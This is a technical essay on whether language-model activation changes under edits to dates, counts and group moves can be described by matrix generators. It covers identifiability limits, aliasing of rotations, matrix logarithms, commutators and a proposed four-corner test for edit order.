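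The RISE prototype, p, has only as many numbers as the embedding. But RISE rotates each sentence in its own plane, whereas a generator rotates every input in the same planes. Applying p twice may not equal applying 2p once, because the second application begins with a new rotation, so RISE isn't a one-parameter group. Freenor and Alvarez prove that two small edits nearly commute, but their bound on the difference between the two orders is about the same size as for any pair of smooth edits, so the result isn't specific to negation or politeness.

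They compared RISE with two fixed baselines, an average difference computed on the sphere and a Procrustes map. The scores are average cosine similarities with the real edited sentence:

| Test | RISE | Average difference | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English grammar pairs (BLiMP) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| English meaning pairs (SICK) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Transfer between languages | 0.74–0.89 | 0.72–0.91 | 0.25–0.62 |

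RISE does about as well as the average difference throughout, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer its rotations. In another table in the same paper, RISE scores from 0.62 to 0.74 on the meaning pairs, so a gap of 0.01 is even less significant. High cosines on the grammar pairs also need careful interpretation, because the two sentences in each pair are nearly identical to begin with.

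The Procrustes results are more informative for generators, because Procrustes applies a single rotation to every input. It was the best of the three maps on English grammar and by far the worst across languages. Freenor and Alvarez conclude that one global rotation is too rigid, but it may instead be too flexible. For their largest embeddings, with 3,072 coordinates, an orthogonal matrix has 4.7 million free parameters, too many for 1,000 sentence pairs to determine. The fitted matrix could therefore be almost arbitrary in directions that the training language rarely uses. Repeating the comparison in a small subspace would distinguish between the two explanations.

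### One matrix for every step

The closest existing test of shared steps comes from image models. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, rotated images by multiples of 90° and asked whether one matrix could describe the effect on a network's activations. Writing h(x) for the activation on image x and gᵖx for the image after p quarter turns, they minimised

‖h(gᵖx) − Mᵖh(x)‖²

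averaged over images and over p from 1 to 4. A half turn therefore has to use M² and can't have a matrix of its own. For the networks' activations, they report the R² of the learned matrix and of the identity, which assumes that nothing changed. The last column here works out how much of the identity's error the matrix removed.

| Network and images | R², identity | R², learned matrix | Error removed |
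|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
| Simple feed-forward autoencoder, shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
| Galaxy image encoder | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% |
| Blood cell image encoder | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

For the two small networks trained on the shapes, a single matrix accounts for nearly all of the change in the activations when the image rotates. The R² values for the three large pretrained networks are also high, but mostly because their activations hardly change. The matrix leaves between 38% and 63% of that small change unexplained. Language models are more like these large networks because they weren't trained on the chosen edit, so I expect the results for a date generator to be closer to those in the lower rows.

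The training objective includes p = 4, the return to the start, so that return can't also serve as a test. A stricter test would be to fit M to quarter turns alone and then predict the half turn, which is the image equivalent of fitting +1 and predicting +3. M doesn't have to be an exponential, so a good fit doesn't by itself show that a generator exists for fractions of a quarter turn. Erdogan and Lucic also study flips, using a second matrix.

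### Maps from one layer to another

Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fit an affine map from the activation at one layer to the activation at a later layer, for the same token in the same prompt. Despite the similar name, this differs from a transport operator in the sense of Culpepper and Olshausen, which relates two different inputs at the same layer. The map between layers has no step or inverse edit, and it can be composed only with maps to further layers.

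Predicting a layer's activations linearly from an earlier layer's is meant to show which features a model carries forward unchanged or by a linear rule, and which it computes afresh. In the one language model that Szablewski and Masiak tested, prediction was usually best between nearby layers. They estimate that the linear channel into layer 10 has about 2,198 effective dimensions from the layer before and 1,291 from ten layers before. They also replaced activations at five of 256 positions with predictions from earlier layers. Predictions from fewer than five layers back did less than 1.2% as much damage to the model's text predictions as setting those activations to zero, while predictions from ten layers back did 7.1% as much.

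The two kinds of map could work together. Suppose T carries the weekday subspace at layer 8 to the one at layer 12, and A and A′ are the generators fitted separately at those layers. If the model transports the day linearly, then editing first and moving up the layers afterwards should give the same result as moving up first:

T exp(tA) ≈ exp(tA′) T.

When T is invertible on the subspace, this means A′ ≈ TAT⁻¹. A researcher can fit all three matrices from separate data and check the equation on unseen templates. If both generators and T predict well on their own but the equation fails, the generators don't describe the same weekday information at the two layers.

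## When pairs fail to determine a single generator

Comparing the generators at two layers makes sense only if the pairs at each layer fit only one generator. Often they fit many equally well, even when the activations have no noise and every step is labeled correctly. Some of these generators differ only in the unit of t, while others put the activation for half a day on opposite sides of the circle.

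### The unit of a step

As in Rao and Ruderman's experiment with images, unlabelled pairs determine only the product tA. A generator that rotates the weekday plane by 25.7° per unit therefore fits as well as one that rotates it by 51.4°. The pairs also don't determine which direction of rotation corresponds to later days.

The labels determine the generator's unit. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) show in *Identifiability and Asymptotics in Learning Homogeneous Linear ODE Systems from Discrete Observations* that, for the equation dh/dt = Ah, multiplying every time by k divides the generator by k. A generator per week is therefore seven times the generator per day, and both give the same edits. This ambiguity is harmless as long as a reported speed or norm includes its unit. Labelling counts by their logarithms changes the ratios between steps, so it amounts to a new claim about the activations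 rather than a change of unit.

### Directions that the pairs never reach

At a width of 4,096, a linear map has 16.8 million entries and each pair supplies 4,096 equations, so the pairs determine a single map only if they include 4,096 linearly independent source activations. Seven weekday centroids span at most seven directions. If a matrix M fits them, so does M + H for any matrix H that sends those directions to zero, which leaves about 99.8% of the map's degrees of freedom undetermined. The full grid of 1,680 prompts constrains the map more, but even if all its activations are linearly independent, it leaves 2,416 directions unconstrained, or 9.9 million degrees of freedom.

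Requiring the map to be orthogonal leaves fewer maps that fit the pairs. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study an idealised setting where two encoders' outputs differ by exactly a rotation. They prove that a Procrustes fit in k dimensions has one solution once the paired vectors span all k. They also prove that the averages and covariances of unpaired data can't identify the rotation when every direction has equal variance. For example, if the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle, a one-day rotation moves the set of points onto itself, so the unlabelled points look the same before and after it.

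When the pairs span fewer directions, the remaining freedom has an exact size. Suppose the summed products of the centred pairs, the matrix C in the Procrustes solution, have rank r at width d. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, show that the best orthogonal matrices form a family with

(d − r)(d − r − 1)/2

free dimensions. The data fix where r directions go. The other d − r directions must fill the space that remains, but any orthogonal arrangement of them fits equally well. Seven centred centroids have rank 6 at most, which leaves 8.36 million of the 8.39 million parameters free.

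Ahmad and his co-authors ran into this problem when they fitted rotations in eight language models with widths from 3,072 to 8,192. Each rotation was fitted to map residual-stream activations for 750 factual claims in one language to the activations for the same claims in English. With 750 centred pairs the rank can't exceed 749, so at width 4,096 the family still has at least 5.6 million dimensions, two thirds of the total. In the two models they examined more closely, the measured ranks were between 710 and 748.

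The freedom hardly mattered for their purpose. On average, about 99% of the squared length of a new claim's centred activation lay in the span of the fitting activations. Refitting the two models with the pure rotation closest to the identity changed their AUROC for separating true from false claims (the chance that a true claim scores higher than a false one) by less than 0.001.

The matrix itself changed a great deal. In Llama-3B, its average distance from the identity fell from 76.5 to 38.7, compared with about 78.4 for a random rotation. In 17 of the 42 fits for these two models, the first solution was a reflection, which has no real generator. Every refit was a proper rotation that matched the training pairs equally well, so the reflections resulted only from how the software filled in the unused directions.

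Ridge regression sends those directions to zero. In the same study, the ridge map averaged 0.786 AUROC, below the unedited models (0.820) and the rotation (0.853). Deleting those directions explains only part of the lower score, since at most 1.7% of an activation lay outside the span, and ridge also rescales the directions inside it. If gradient descent starts from a zero generator, the fitted generator leaves the unseen directions unchanged, because every update is made from observed activations. This is a sensible default when the edit should preserve the missed train, though the pairs don't test it.

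Working in a small subspace makes the choice explicit. In six dimensions, the seven centroids are just enough to determine an affine map for the one-day step, but the map describes only what happens within that subspace.

Following one activation through many steps can't replace a variety of starting points. Petrica and Popescu (2024), in *Generic local identifiability for ODE inverse problems from discrete observations*, consider an activation x and the one-step map B = exp(A). Observations at d equal steps pin down A among nearby matrices exactly when

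x, Bx, B²x, …, Bᵈ⁻¹x

form a basis of the d-dimensional space. If they don't, there are other generators arbitrarily close to A that agree with it at every whole step. A weekday path repeats after seven days, so it reaches at most seven directions however many weeks it covers. Two planes that turn at the same speed cause the same failure, because a path from one starting point then stays in a two-dimensional slice of the four dimensions. Prompts from other templates supply the missing starting points.

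### Extra turns between observed days

Enough independent activations determine exp(A), but they may not determine A. Adding full turns to each day's rotation leaves every whole-day activation where it was, so the weekday pairs fit every generator of the form

Aₘ = (2π/7 + 2πm)J,

where m is a whole number of extra turns per day and a negative m means turning the other way.

| Extra turns per day | After a third of a day | After half a day | After one day |
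|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1° | 25.7° | 51.4° |
| 1 | 137.1° | 205.7° | 51.4° |
| 2 | 257.1° | 25.7° | 51.4° |
| 3 | 17.1° | 205.7° | 51.4° |
| −1 | 257.1° | 205.7° | 51.4° |

The halfway point from Monday to Tuesday is (0.901, 0.434) if the rotation includes no extra turns, and (−0.901, −0.434), on the opposite side of the circle, if it includes one. If the weekdays occupy three planes, each plane can have its own number of extra turns, so the same whole-day data are consistent with eight different half-day activations.

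The problem is familiar from biology, where measurements of gene activity are often far apart in time. Yue, Thunberg and Gonçalves call it system aliasing in *Inverse Problems for Matrix Exponential in System Identification* (2016). Their results concern general linear systems and apply to activations only if a single generator describes the activations.

Recovering A from T = exp(A) means taking a matrix logarithm. *Logarithms and Square Roots of Real Matrices* (Gallier, 2008) gives the standard uniqueness theorem for real matrices. If no eigenvalue of T is zero or a negative real number, then T has exactly one real logarithm whose eigenvalues all have imaginary parts strictly between −π and π, called the principal logarithm. For a plane rotation, these imaginary parts are plus and minus the angle per step, so the principal logarithm is the generator that turns every plane by less than half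 a turn per step.

The theorem doesn't rule out faster generators. When the observations form a basis in the sense above, Petrica and Popescu show that A is the only real generator that fits if and only if every eigenvalue of T is real. Otherwise, a generator can add any number of full turns to the rotation for each conjugate pair of non-real eigenvalues, independently of the other pairs, and still fit. Wang and colleagues prove that d + 1 equally spaced observations determine A when it has d distinct real eigenvalues and the path spans all d dimensions. Such a generator stretches and shrinks activations without rotating them.

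Pairs can also fail to determine a single generator when a count lies along a straight line. In the coordinates (x, 1), adding one to the count has the matrix [[1, 1],[0, 1]], whose only real logarithm is [[0, 1],[0, 0]], so the generator is unique. In a wider space, another generator can add one to the count while rotating an unrelated plane through a full circle. Pairs of whole counts can't distinguish the two generators, because each full rotation returns the plane to where it started. After half a count, the second generator would have reversed everything the activation holds in that plane, which might include an unrelated detail from the text, such as a missed train.

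Yue, Thunberg and Gonçalves also give a sampling rule. The principal logarithm recovers the true generator only if every plane rotates by less than half a turn between observations; at exactly half a turn, the direction is ambiguous. One-day weekday steps satisfy this rule if the planes rotate by 51.4°, 102.9° and 154.3°. Fitting the number helix only to pairs with a step of +3 violates it. The helix's period-5 plane rotates by 72° per count, or 216° over three counts, which the logarithm returns as −144°, or −48° per count. More +3 pairs won't reveal the mistake, but a single accurate +1 pair will, because the predicted rotation for that step is off by 120°.

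### Observations between the steps

Using whole-number steps of different sizes helps only until the pairs determine the one-step map, exp(A). Pairs with steps of +2 and +3 together determine it, since exp(3A) exp(−2A) = exp(A). Adding or subtracting whole numbers always gives a whole number, so more pairs with whole-number steps can't distinguish the rows of the table.

An observation at half a day would rule out aliases with an odd number of extra turns, but not those with an even number. For an observation at a/b of a day, in lowest terms, Petrica and Popescu show that an alias with b extra turns still fits. Yue, Thunberg and colleagues (2016), in *System Aliasing in Dynamic Network Reconstruction*, propose a second sampling interval as a test for aliasing. The row with two extra turns contradicts their lemma that any interval that isn't a whole multiple of the first will expose an alias.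 A mismatch at half a day proves that the generator is wrong, but a match doesn't prove that it is right.

Half-day data determine the rotation if we also assume that every plane turns by less than a full turn per day. This is a weaker assumption than the one needed for whole-day data, which is that every plane turns by less than half a turn per day.

In theory, no limit is needed if one observation comes at an irrational time. Petrica and Popescu prove that if observations at whole steps already form a basis, one more exact observation at an irrational number of steps rules out every generator except the true one. Repeatedly adding and subtracting that time and whole steps gets arbitrarily close to any real number, so two generators that agree at these times must agree at all times.

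The proof works only if the observation is exact. Suppose the additional observation is at √2 days. An alias with 12 extra turns per day misses it by 10.6°, one with 29 extra turns by 4.4°, and one with 70 by 1.8°. The weekday centroids of Llama-3.1-8B depart from even spacing by up to about 8°, so an error of 4.4° would not be a good reason to reject the alias with 29 extra turns. Better measurements don't solve this, because some faster alias always comes closer. Any error, however small, can change the best-fitting generator by an arbitrarily large amount, which is why Petrica and Popescu describe the map from observations to generator as discontinuous.

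When all the observations follow one starting activation, closer spacing increases the worst-case error in A. With d equally spaced observations in d dimensions, this error grows in proportion to h⁻ᵈ as the spacing h shrinks, so halving an already short spacing in six dimensions multiplies the error by about 64. With a single step from each of six independent starting activations, halving the spacing only doubles the error, which is another reason to use many templates.

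Prompts rarely provide a clean half step. Years can be divided into months and hours into minutes, but changing "Monday" to "Monday noon" also adds a token, and models may not represent positions between weekdays.

### A sign flip that no real generator produces

Sometimes the pairs determine the one-step map exactly, but no real generator exists. For example, the parity coordinate of the number helix is 1 for even counts and −1 for odd ones. The 1 × 1 matrix M = [−1] describes a step of one count exactly, but it has no real generator because exp(a) is positive for every real number a.

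Gallier notes that many real matrices lack a real logarithm. The matrix for parity is one of them, because its eigenvalue −1 appears only once. If A is real and exp(A) has the eigenvalue −1, then A has an eigenvalue that is an odd multiple of iπ. Non-real eigenvalues of a real matrix come in conjugate pairs, and both members of this pair give −1, so −1 must appear an even number of times in exp(A). In general, a real matrix T has a real logarithm exactly when it is invertible and, for each negative eigenvalue, every size of Jordan block (the pieces into which a matrix splits when it can't be made diagonal) occurs an even number of times. Adding the constant coordinate doesn't help, because it only adds an eigenvalue of +1.

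Gradient descent raises no error when this happens. With only forward pairs, it makes a increasingly negative and shrinks the parity coordinate towards zero. With each pair in both directions, the best value is a = 0, which leaves the coordinate unchanged, so editing the count from four to five would keep the parity of four. Applying M repeatedly gives the correct parity, because M² is the identity and M³ is M again. A matrix map can therefore fit whole-count pairs better than every generator and still pass all the composition tests.

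Adding a second dimension makes a generator possible, as in the period-2 block of the number helix. With even counts at (1, 0) and odd counts at (−1, 0), the generator A = πJ rotates the activation by half a turn each time the count increases by one, and places the activation for half a count at (0, 1).

The repair assumes that the activation has an unused direction, because adding one to the count now reverses a second direction as well as the parity coordinate. If that second direction holds information about the sentence, the edit damages that information. A researcher can use pairs of prompts to check whether the second coordinate changes sign in individual activations when the count rises by one. If it stays the same, the true map has only one eigenvalue of −1 in this plane and the repair is wrong.

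Even when the repair is allowed, the pairs don't determine the path. For any nonzero number c, let

A_c = π[[0, −1/c],[c, 0]].

Each of these matrices satisfies exp(A_c) = −I, but after half a count it carries (1, 0) to (0, c). The halfway activation can therefore be anywhere on the second axis except zero, while the edits between whole counts are the same for every c. Higham (2020), in *What Is the Matrix Logarithm?*, explains that repeated eigenvalues make this possible and gives a continuous family of logarithms of the 3 × 3 identity matrix as an example. Unlike the aliases of the weekday rotation, which are discrete, these generators vary continuously, so a fit can move from one to another without changing its error.

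A small error in the fitted map can also determine whether a generator exists. If noise splits the two eigenvalues of −1 into −0.98 and −1.03, neither is repeated, so the map has no real logarithm. If noise turns them into a conjugate pair near −1, a real logarithm exists, with a rotation of nearly 180° whose direction depends on the noise.

### Choosing among generators that fit equally well

Fitting software usually returns only one of the generators that fit the pairs. This is usually the slowest rotation, either because the software takes the principal logarithm or because gradient descent starts near zero. That choice is correct only if no part of the activation rotates by more than half a circle between neighbouring values. Suppose a model represented the hour of the day as an angle on its own circle. The angle would make one full turn between Monday noon and Tuesday noon, so pairs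 a whole number of days apart would show no change in it. The slowest generator would therefore leave the hour at noon after half a day, when it should be midnight.

Penalising the norm of A often favours slow rotations too, but the result depends on the coordinates. The norm of A_c is π√(c² + 1/c²), which is smallest at c = 1 and c = −1. If a researcher doubles the scale of the second coordinate before fitting, the norm is smallest at c = 0.5 and c = −0.5 in the original coordinates, which also changes the halfway activation. Yao and colleagues note more generally that using absolute norms assumes a fixed scale. Favouring small matrices in one coordinate system therefore gives only weak evidence about the path a model would use.

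In *Inverse Problems for Matrix Exponential in System Identification*, Yue and colleagues show that a suitable bound on the norm leaves finitely many aliases, and they add a second preference by choosing the one with the most zero entries. This is reasonable for a gene network, where each entry represents one gene's influence on another and most influences are absent. There is no comparable reason to expect zeros in a generator written in activation coordinates.

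Requiring A to be skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A) makes exp(tA) preserve lengths at every t. In k dimensions, this reduces the free entries from k² to k(k − 1)/2, and in the parity example it leaves only c = 1 and c = −1. It doesn't remove aliasing, since every Aₘ in the weekday example is skew-symmetric. We also can't confirm skew-symmetry from whole-step data. With c = 3, exp(tA_c) preserves all lengths at every whole count t, but between counts the path from (1, 0) reaches three times its starting distance from the centre.

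For parity, the data and all three rules together also fail to distinguish c = 1 from c = −1. The two generators have the same norm and speed, and both are skew-symmetric, but one passes through (0, 1) on the way to the next count and the other through (0, −1).

Fits that use different rules are easier to compare through exp(A) than through A. The relation A′ ≈ TAT⁻¹, where T is now the map between two layers, can fail just because the layers' fits have different numbers of extra full turns. The relation T exp(A) ≈ exp(A′)T can still hold, and whole-day pairs can test only this second relation.

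Whole-step predictions depend only on exp(A), so two generators with the same exp(A) have the same error on every whole-step pair, including pairs from new templates and held-out values. When exp(A) has only one real logarithm, the assumption of a single constant generator determines the path between whole steps. For example, a count could move along a line steadily as t or unevenly as t + 0.3 sin 2πt, and the two paths would agree at every whole number t. More whole-number data can locate those shared points more accurately but can't determine which path the activation takes between them.

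## Several generators and the order of edits

Changing both the day and the number of boxes in a prompt takes two generators, A for the day and B for the count. Editing the day first can give a different activation from editing the count first, even though the finished prompt is the same. This can't happen with a single generator, because multiples of the same matrix commute.

### Two quarter turns

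Rotations in three dimensions show that order can matter. Let X be a 90° rotation about the first axis, which sends (x, y, z) to (x, −z, y), and let Z be a 90° rotation about the third axis, which sends (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z). Both orders below start from (1, 0, 0).

| Order | After the first rotation | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Z, then X | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| X, then Z | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

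The two end points are a quarter of a circle apart. If each rotation is 10°, the two orders give overall rotations that differ by about 1.7°, and at 1° they differ by about 0.02°. The difference shrinks this fast because it depends on the product of the two angles.

The Baker–Campbell–Hausdorff formula writes two successive edits as one exponential. To second order,

exp(sA) exp(tB) = exp( sA + tB + (st/2)[A,B] + … ).

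The matrix next to the activation acts first, so this is a count edit followed by a date edit. The reverse order changes the sign of the commutator term. The term arises because exp(sA) exp(tB) contains st AB, while exp(sA + tB) contains (st/2)(AB + BA), and the difference is (st/2)[A,B]. The later terms are all nested commutators, so they vanish when A and B commute. The series converges only for small enough edits, and for 90° rotations its first terms give only a rough approximation.

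The joint edit exp(sA + tB) is therefore a third option, about halfway between the two orders. In the example it sends (1, 0, 0) to (0.197, 0.563, 0.803), which neither order reaches. Alternating many tiny edits, such as a hundredth of a day and then a hundredth of a box, gives the same result. A sequential edit is closer to how a prompt changes, with one word changing and then the other.

A joint fit and a sequential fit are different models unless the generators commute. Culpepper and Olshausen's dictionary is joint because it adds the weighted matrices before taking the exponential. Sohl-Dickstein and his co-authors instead multiply separate one-parameter groups, as Cohen and Welling (2014) note in *Learning the Irreducible Representations of Commutative Lie Groups*. Only pairs that change both the day and the count can distinguish the two models, since both reduce to exp(sA) when only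 one fact changes (t = 0).

### Generators that mix the date with the count

With unlabelled pairs, the joint model has a more basic problem. The same edit can be written with different generators:

sA + tB = ((s + t)/2)(A + B) + ((s − t)/2)(A − B).

A dictionary containing A + B and A − B fits every pair as well as one containing A and B, but neither A + B nor A − B edits only the date. In general, any invertible matrix R gives new generators A′ⱼ = Σᵢ RᵢⱼAᵢ, and the coefficients c′ = R⁻¹c keep the fit unchanged. The pairs therefore determine only the set of all linear combinations of the generators. The sequential model has the same ambiguity if the generators commute, but if they don't, recombining them usually changes its predictions.

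The size penalty from the transport-operator objective has the same value for the true generators, A and B, as for the mixed generators, (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2, so it can't be used to choose between them. The sparsity penalty does differ, but which generators it favours depends on the data. For a pair that changes only the day by one, the coefficients add up to 1 with the true generators and 1.41 with the mixed ones. For a pair that adds one day and one box, they add up to 2 with the true generators and 1.41 with the mixed ones. If the day and the number of boxes usually rose together in the data, the sparsity penalty would favour the mixed generators.

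Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, prove when sparsity is enough for difference vectors. Their autoencoder takes the difference between two activations and rewrites it as a few concept shifts, each with its own direction. Without sparsity, it recovers the directions only up to an invertible mixing. With sparsity, it recovers each direction, but not its sign, its scale or which concept it belongs to. The proof needs four assumptions:

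1. The activation is a linear function of the concepts.
2. The concepts that vary have linearly independent directions.
3. The shifts in the data span every combination of those concepts.
4. For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must between them change all the others, and the sizes of the shifts must vary continuously.

When the only concepts are a day and a count, the fourth assumption requires some pairs that change only the day and some that change only the count. With three concepts, the assumption can hold even if every pair changes two of them.

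Whole-number steps break the continuity requirement, which can lead to the wrong directions. Suppose the days lie on a line from Monday to Sunday. Each template then has 252 pairs that change only the day, 462 that change only the count, and 196 that change both by the same step. The theorem's criterion is the number of nonzero coefficients, so the best two directions are the ones that contain the most pairs. With the full grid, these are correctly the day and the count. If a researcher dropped a quarter of the day-only pairs, "one more day and one more box" would replace the day as a direction. With continuous step sizes, the pairs that change both facts would hardly ever share a direction.

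In tests on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B, Joshi and colleagues scored how well the learned directions matched the concept labels, with 1 as a perfect match. When two concepts were correlated, their method scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for a pretrained sparse autoencoder. On a dataset about sycophancy, it scored 0.71, while a classifier trained on the labels scored 1.00. A circle of weekdays violates the first assumption, so the theorem is more relevant to counts. The theorem also can't show whether the order of edits matters, because adding difference vectors gives the same result in any order.

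For generators, each kind of information removes a different part of the ambiguity:

| Information added | What it settles | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity, under suitable conditions | The mixing of generators | Which generator is which, their signs and their scales |
| Pairs known to change one fact | Which generator belongs to the date | Sign and scale |
| Labelled steps for those pairs | Sign and scale | Action outside the data span, extra full turns between steps, and whether the edits combine jointly or in sequence |

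Counterfactual prompts provide the last two kinds of information from the start, so the researcher can fit A to the day-only pairs and B to the count-only pairs.

### Why date and count edits should commute

In "On Monday, she packed four boxes", replacing Monday with Wednesday and then four with nine gives the same prompt as making the two changes in the reverse order. The activation at "boxes" is therefore the same too. Write h(d, c) for the activation with day d and count c. If both generators were exact, then

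exp(tB) exp(sA) h(d, c) = h(d + s, c + t) = exp(sA) exp(tB) h(d, c).

If the edits commuted for all small real values of s and t, comparing the terms in st would give ABh = BAh, or [A,B]h = 0, at every observed activation. The prompts provide only whole steps, so they show that the edits commute at those steps but not necessarily that the generators commute.

By Wermuth's theorem, exp(A) and exp(B) commute exactly when A and B do, provided that the spectra of both matrices are 2πi-congruence-free (Szczygielski, 2019, *Note on Wermuth's theorem on commuting operator exponentials*). This means that no two eigenvalues of the same matrix differ by a nonzero whole multiple of 2πi. For activations, the theorem applies to the two maps restricted to the data span, as long as neither edit takes an activation out of that span.

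The condition holds whenever every plane rotates by less than half a turn per step, as the three possible weekday planes do. The number helix violates it, because its parity plane rotates by exactly half a turn per count and has the eigenvalues πi and −πi. Szczygielski uses the same rotation as a counterexample. Let

A = [[0, π],[−π, 0]] and B = [[0, a],[a, 0]].

Then exp(A) = −I, which commutes with every matrix, but [A,B] = [[2πa, 0],[0, −2πa]], which isn't zero unless a is.

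*Commuting exponentials in dimension at most 3* (2011) splits any generator A uniquely into F + Δ, where F is the principal logarithm of exp(A), extended to allow eigenvalues with an imaginary part of exactly π, and exp(Δ) = I. If exp(A) and exp(B) commute, so do the F parts of A and B. If A and B still don't commute, the cause is their Δ parts, which add full turns that can't be detected from activation pairs one whole step apart.

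If slow generators fitted to the date and the count don't commute on the observed activations, at least one of them is wrong on those activations. Suppose each additional box moves the centre of the weekday circle by a vector m within the plane of the circle. If the fit uses only this plane, the best difference vector for the count is m, and it is exact. The best rotation for the date is about the average centre, so it also rotates the shift caused by the count, as it would rotate a shift from the context. Applying the two generators in different orders therefore gives different activations. Someone looking only at the matrices might wrongly conclude that the model represents the order of the edits.

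The repair is to include a direction that records the count. Let p be the position in the weekday plane and c the count. The date generator can then rotate about a moving centre:

date: dp/ds = (2π/7)J(p − cm), dc/ds = 0

count: dp/dt = m, dc/dt = 1.

The count edit adds m to both p and cm, so p − cm doesn't change and the two generators commute exactly. Both generators are still linear once the activation has the constant coordinate. A nonzero commutator can therefore mean that the subspace is missing a direction, which is more useful to know than that the fit has some error.

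The pairs don't constrain [A,B] outside the data span, so the size of the whole commutator matrix is a poor measure of how much the order of edits matters. A better measure is the length of [A,B]h relative to the lengths of ABh and BAh, where h is an activation from a held-out prompt.

### Doubling, adding one and tracking a state

Other edits should not commute. If the count is three, doubling it and then adding one gives seven, while adding one and then doubling gives eight. With the count x on a line and the constant coordinate attached, the generators are

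D = [[ln 2, 0],[0, 0]] for doubling and N = [[0, 1],[0, 0]] for adding one.

Their commutator is [D,N] = (ln 2)N, or about 0.69N. The joint edit exp(D + N) takes 3 to 7.44, close to the midpoint of 7 and 8, as the second-order formula predicts.

This example works only if the model stores the count on a line. The number helix also encodes parity, which doubling erases because every doubled count is even, so no generator can produce doubling exactly. A fit for "double" would have to leave out the parity coordinate or have some error in it.

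*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* studies a task where order matters and the right answer is always known. A prompt gives a starting state and a sequence of moves, and the model writes the state after each move. Each state has a visible part, which depends only on how often each move occurs, and a hidden bit, which depends on their order. The moves come from one of two eight-element groups, the quaternion group Q8 or the dihedral group D8 (the symmetries of a square). In Q8, for example, ij = k and ji = −k, which have the same visible part but different hidden bits.

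The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the task, then flipped the hidden bit in the activation at the current state without changing the printed token. They tested cases where the original and edited states lead to different next bits. The model followed the edited state 80% of the time for Q8 and 91% for D8, compared with about 2% when they edited an unrelated subspace of the same size. When they kept the edited state and changed the next move, the prediction changed to match. Mistral-7B, trained on the same tasks, followed the edit 93% of the time for Q8 and 94% for D8.

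A language model can therefore store an order-dependent quantity in a small part of its activation and use it in the next computation. One direction was enough for the full effect in Q8, and two were enough in D8. The model learned this through special training on explicit intermediate states, so it may not track order this way in ordinary text. These edits add the difference between two average activations, so they show that the hidden bit has a causal role but not that a move acts on the activations through a matrix.

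Q8 and D8 would be good test cases for fitting generators because their multiplication tables determine the correct result. For a move m, the researcher would pair activations at state s with activations at state ms. Multiplication by i or j in Q8 is a rotation in four dimensions, so it has a real generator, and reversing the order of i and j should change the sign of their product. D8 is less suitable because it includes reflections of the square, which need an extra dimension, as parity does. Experiments would still have to test whether the trained models' activations follow either pattern.

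### A four-corner test

Testing whether a model keeps track of the order of two edits requires comparing the commutator of the fitted matrices with activations recorded after both edits. For edits to the date and the count, four prompts are enough: the original, one with a new day, one with a new count, and one with both. For "double" and "add one", the test needs two prompts with both edits, one for each order, because the two orders give different results.

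Write h₀ for the starting activation, h_A and h_B for the activations after one edit, and h_AB and h_BA for the recorded results of doing A first or B first. Each side of the square has a prediction error:

e₁ = exp(sA)h₀ − h_A

e₂ = exp(tB)h_A − h_AB

e₃ = exp(tB)h₀ − h_B

e₄ = exp(sA)h_B − h_BA.

The predicted gap between the two orders is then

exp(tB) exp(sA)h₀ − exp(sA) exp(tB)h₀ = (h_AB − h_BA) + e₂ − e₄ + exp(tB)e₁ − exp(sA)e₃.

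The exponentials in the last two terms act on errors, so their translation parts drop out. For the date and the count, h_AB and h_BA are identical because they come from the same prompt, so the whole predicted gap is fitting error. For edits that don't commute, an accurate fit should reproduce the size and direction of the recorded gap.

| Recorded gap | Predicted gap | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
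| Zero | Near zero | The generators commute on these activations |
| Zero | Large | At least one generator is wrong |
| Large | Matches the recorded gap | The fit captures a real effect of order |
| Large | Near zero | The fit misses the effect of order |
| Large | Large, but in another direction | Fitting error, possibly mixed with a real effect |

The researcher should fit A and B only to pairs that change one thing and use new templates for the corners. Training the joint model on pairs that change both things as well may improve its fit to the training pairs, but then the far corner is no longer a held-out test. The side errors also matter, because two generators that are both zero commute perfectly but make no edit.

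The experiment needs a control for word order. "She doubled the number of boxes and then added one" and "She added one box and then doubled the number" put their words in different positions, which can change the activation even if the model ignores the arithmetic. The control swaps "added one" and "added two", whose order doesn't affect the result. The recorded gap between activations should be clearly larger for the doubling pair than for the control pair. In the Q8 task, the control swaps the order of a move and its inverse.

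A test that distinguishes real order effects from error should compare both orders with the recorded corners. Taking larger steps isn't enough, because any two matrices that don't commute give a gap that grows roughly with st when the steps are small, whether they describe the model well or badly. A good match between the joint edit and one of the sequential edits isn't enough either. *On Commuting Exponentials in Low Dimensions* gives 2 × 2 complex matrices for which exp(tA) exp(B) = exp(tA + B) for every nonzero t, although the reverse order gives a different result.

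### Learning several generators at once

Some methods fit a set of generators. A natural requirement is that the set be closed, meaning that the commutator of any two members is a weighted sum of the members. Such a set spans a Lie algebra. The date and count generators form a closed set because their commutator is zero, and D and N form one because their commutator is a multiple of N. The generators of rotations about the first and third axes don't, because their commutator generates rotations about the second axis. A dictionary with only two generators can't contain the whole group of three-dimensional rotations.

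*Deep Learning Symmetries and Their Lie Groups, Algebras, and Subalgebras* (Forestano, Matchev and colleagues, 2023) turns this requirement into a loss. For each pair of generators, the researchers subtract the best weighted sum of the learned generators from the commutator and penalise the squared size of the remainder. Another term makes the generators differ from one another, and a third requires each to leave a given label unchanged. They have to set the number of generators in advance. If the total loss can't reach zero, they conclude that no closed set of that size exists, and the largest successful size gives the full algebra.

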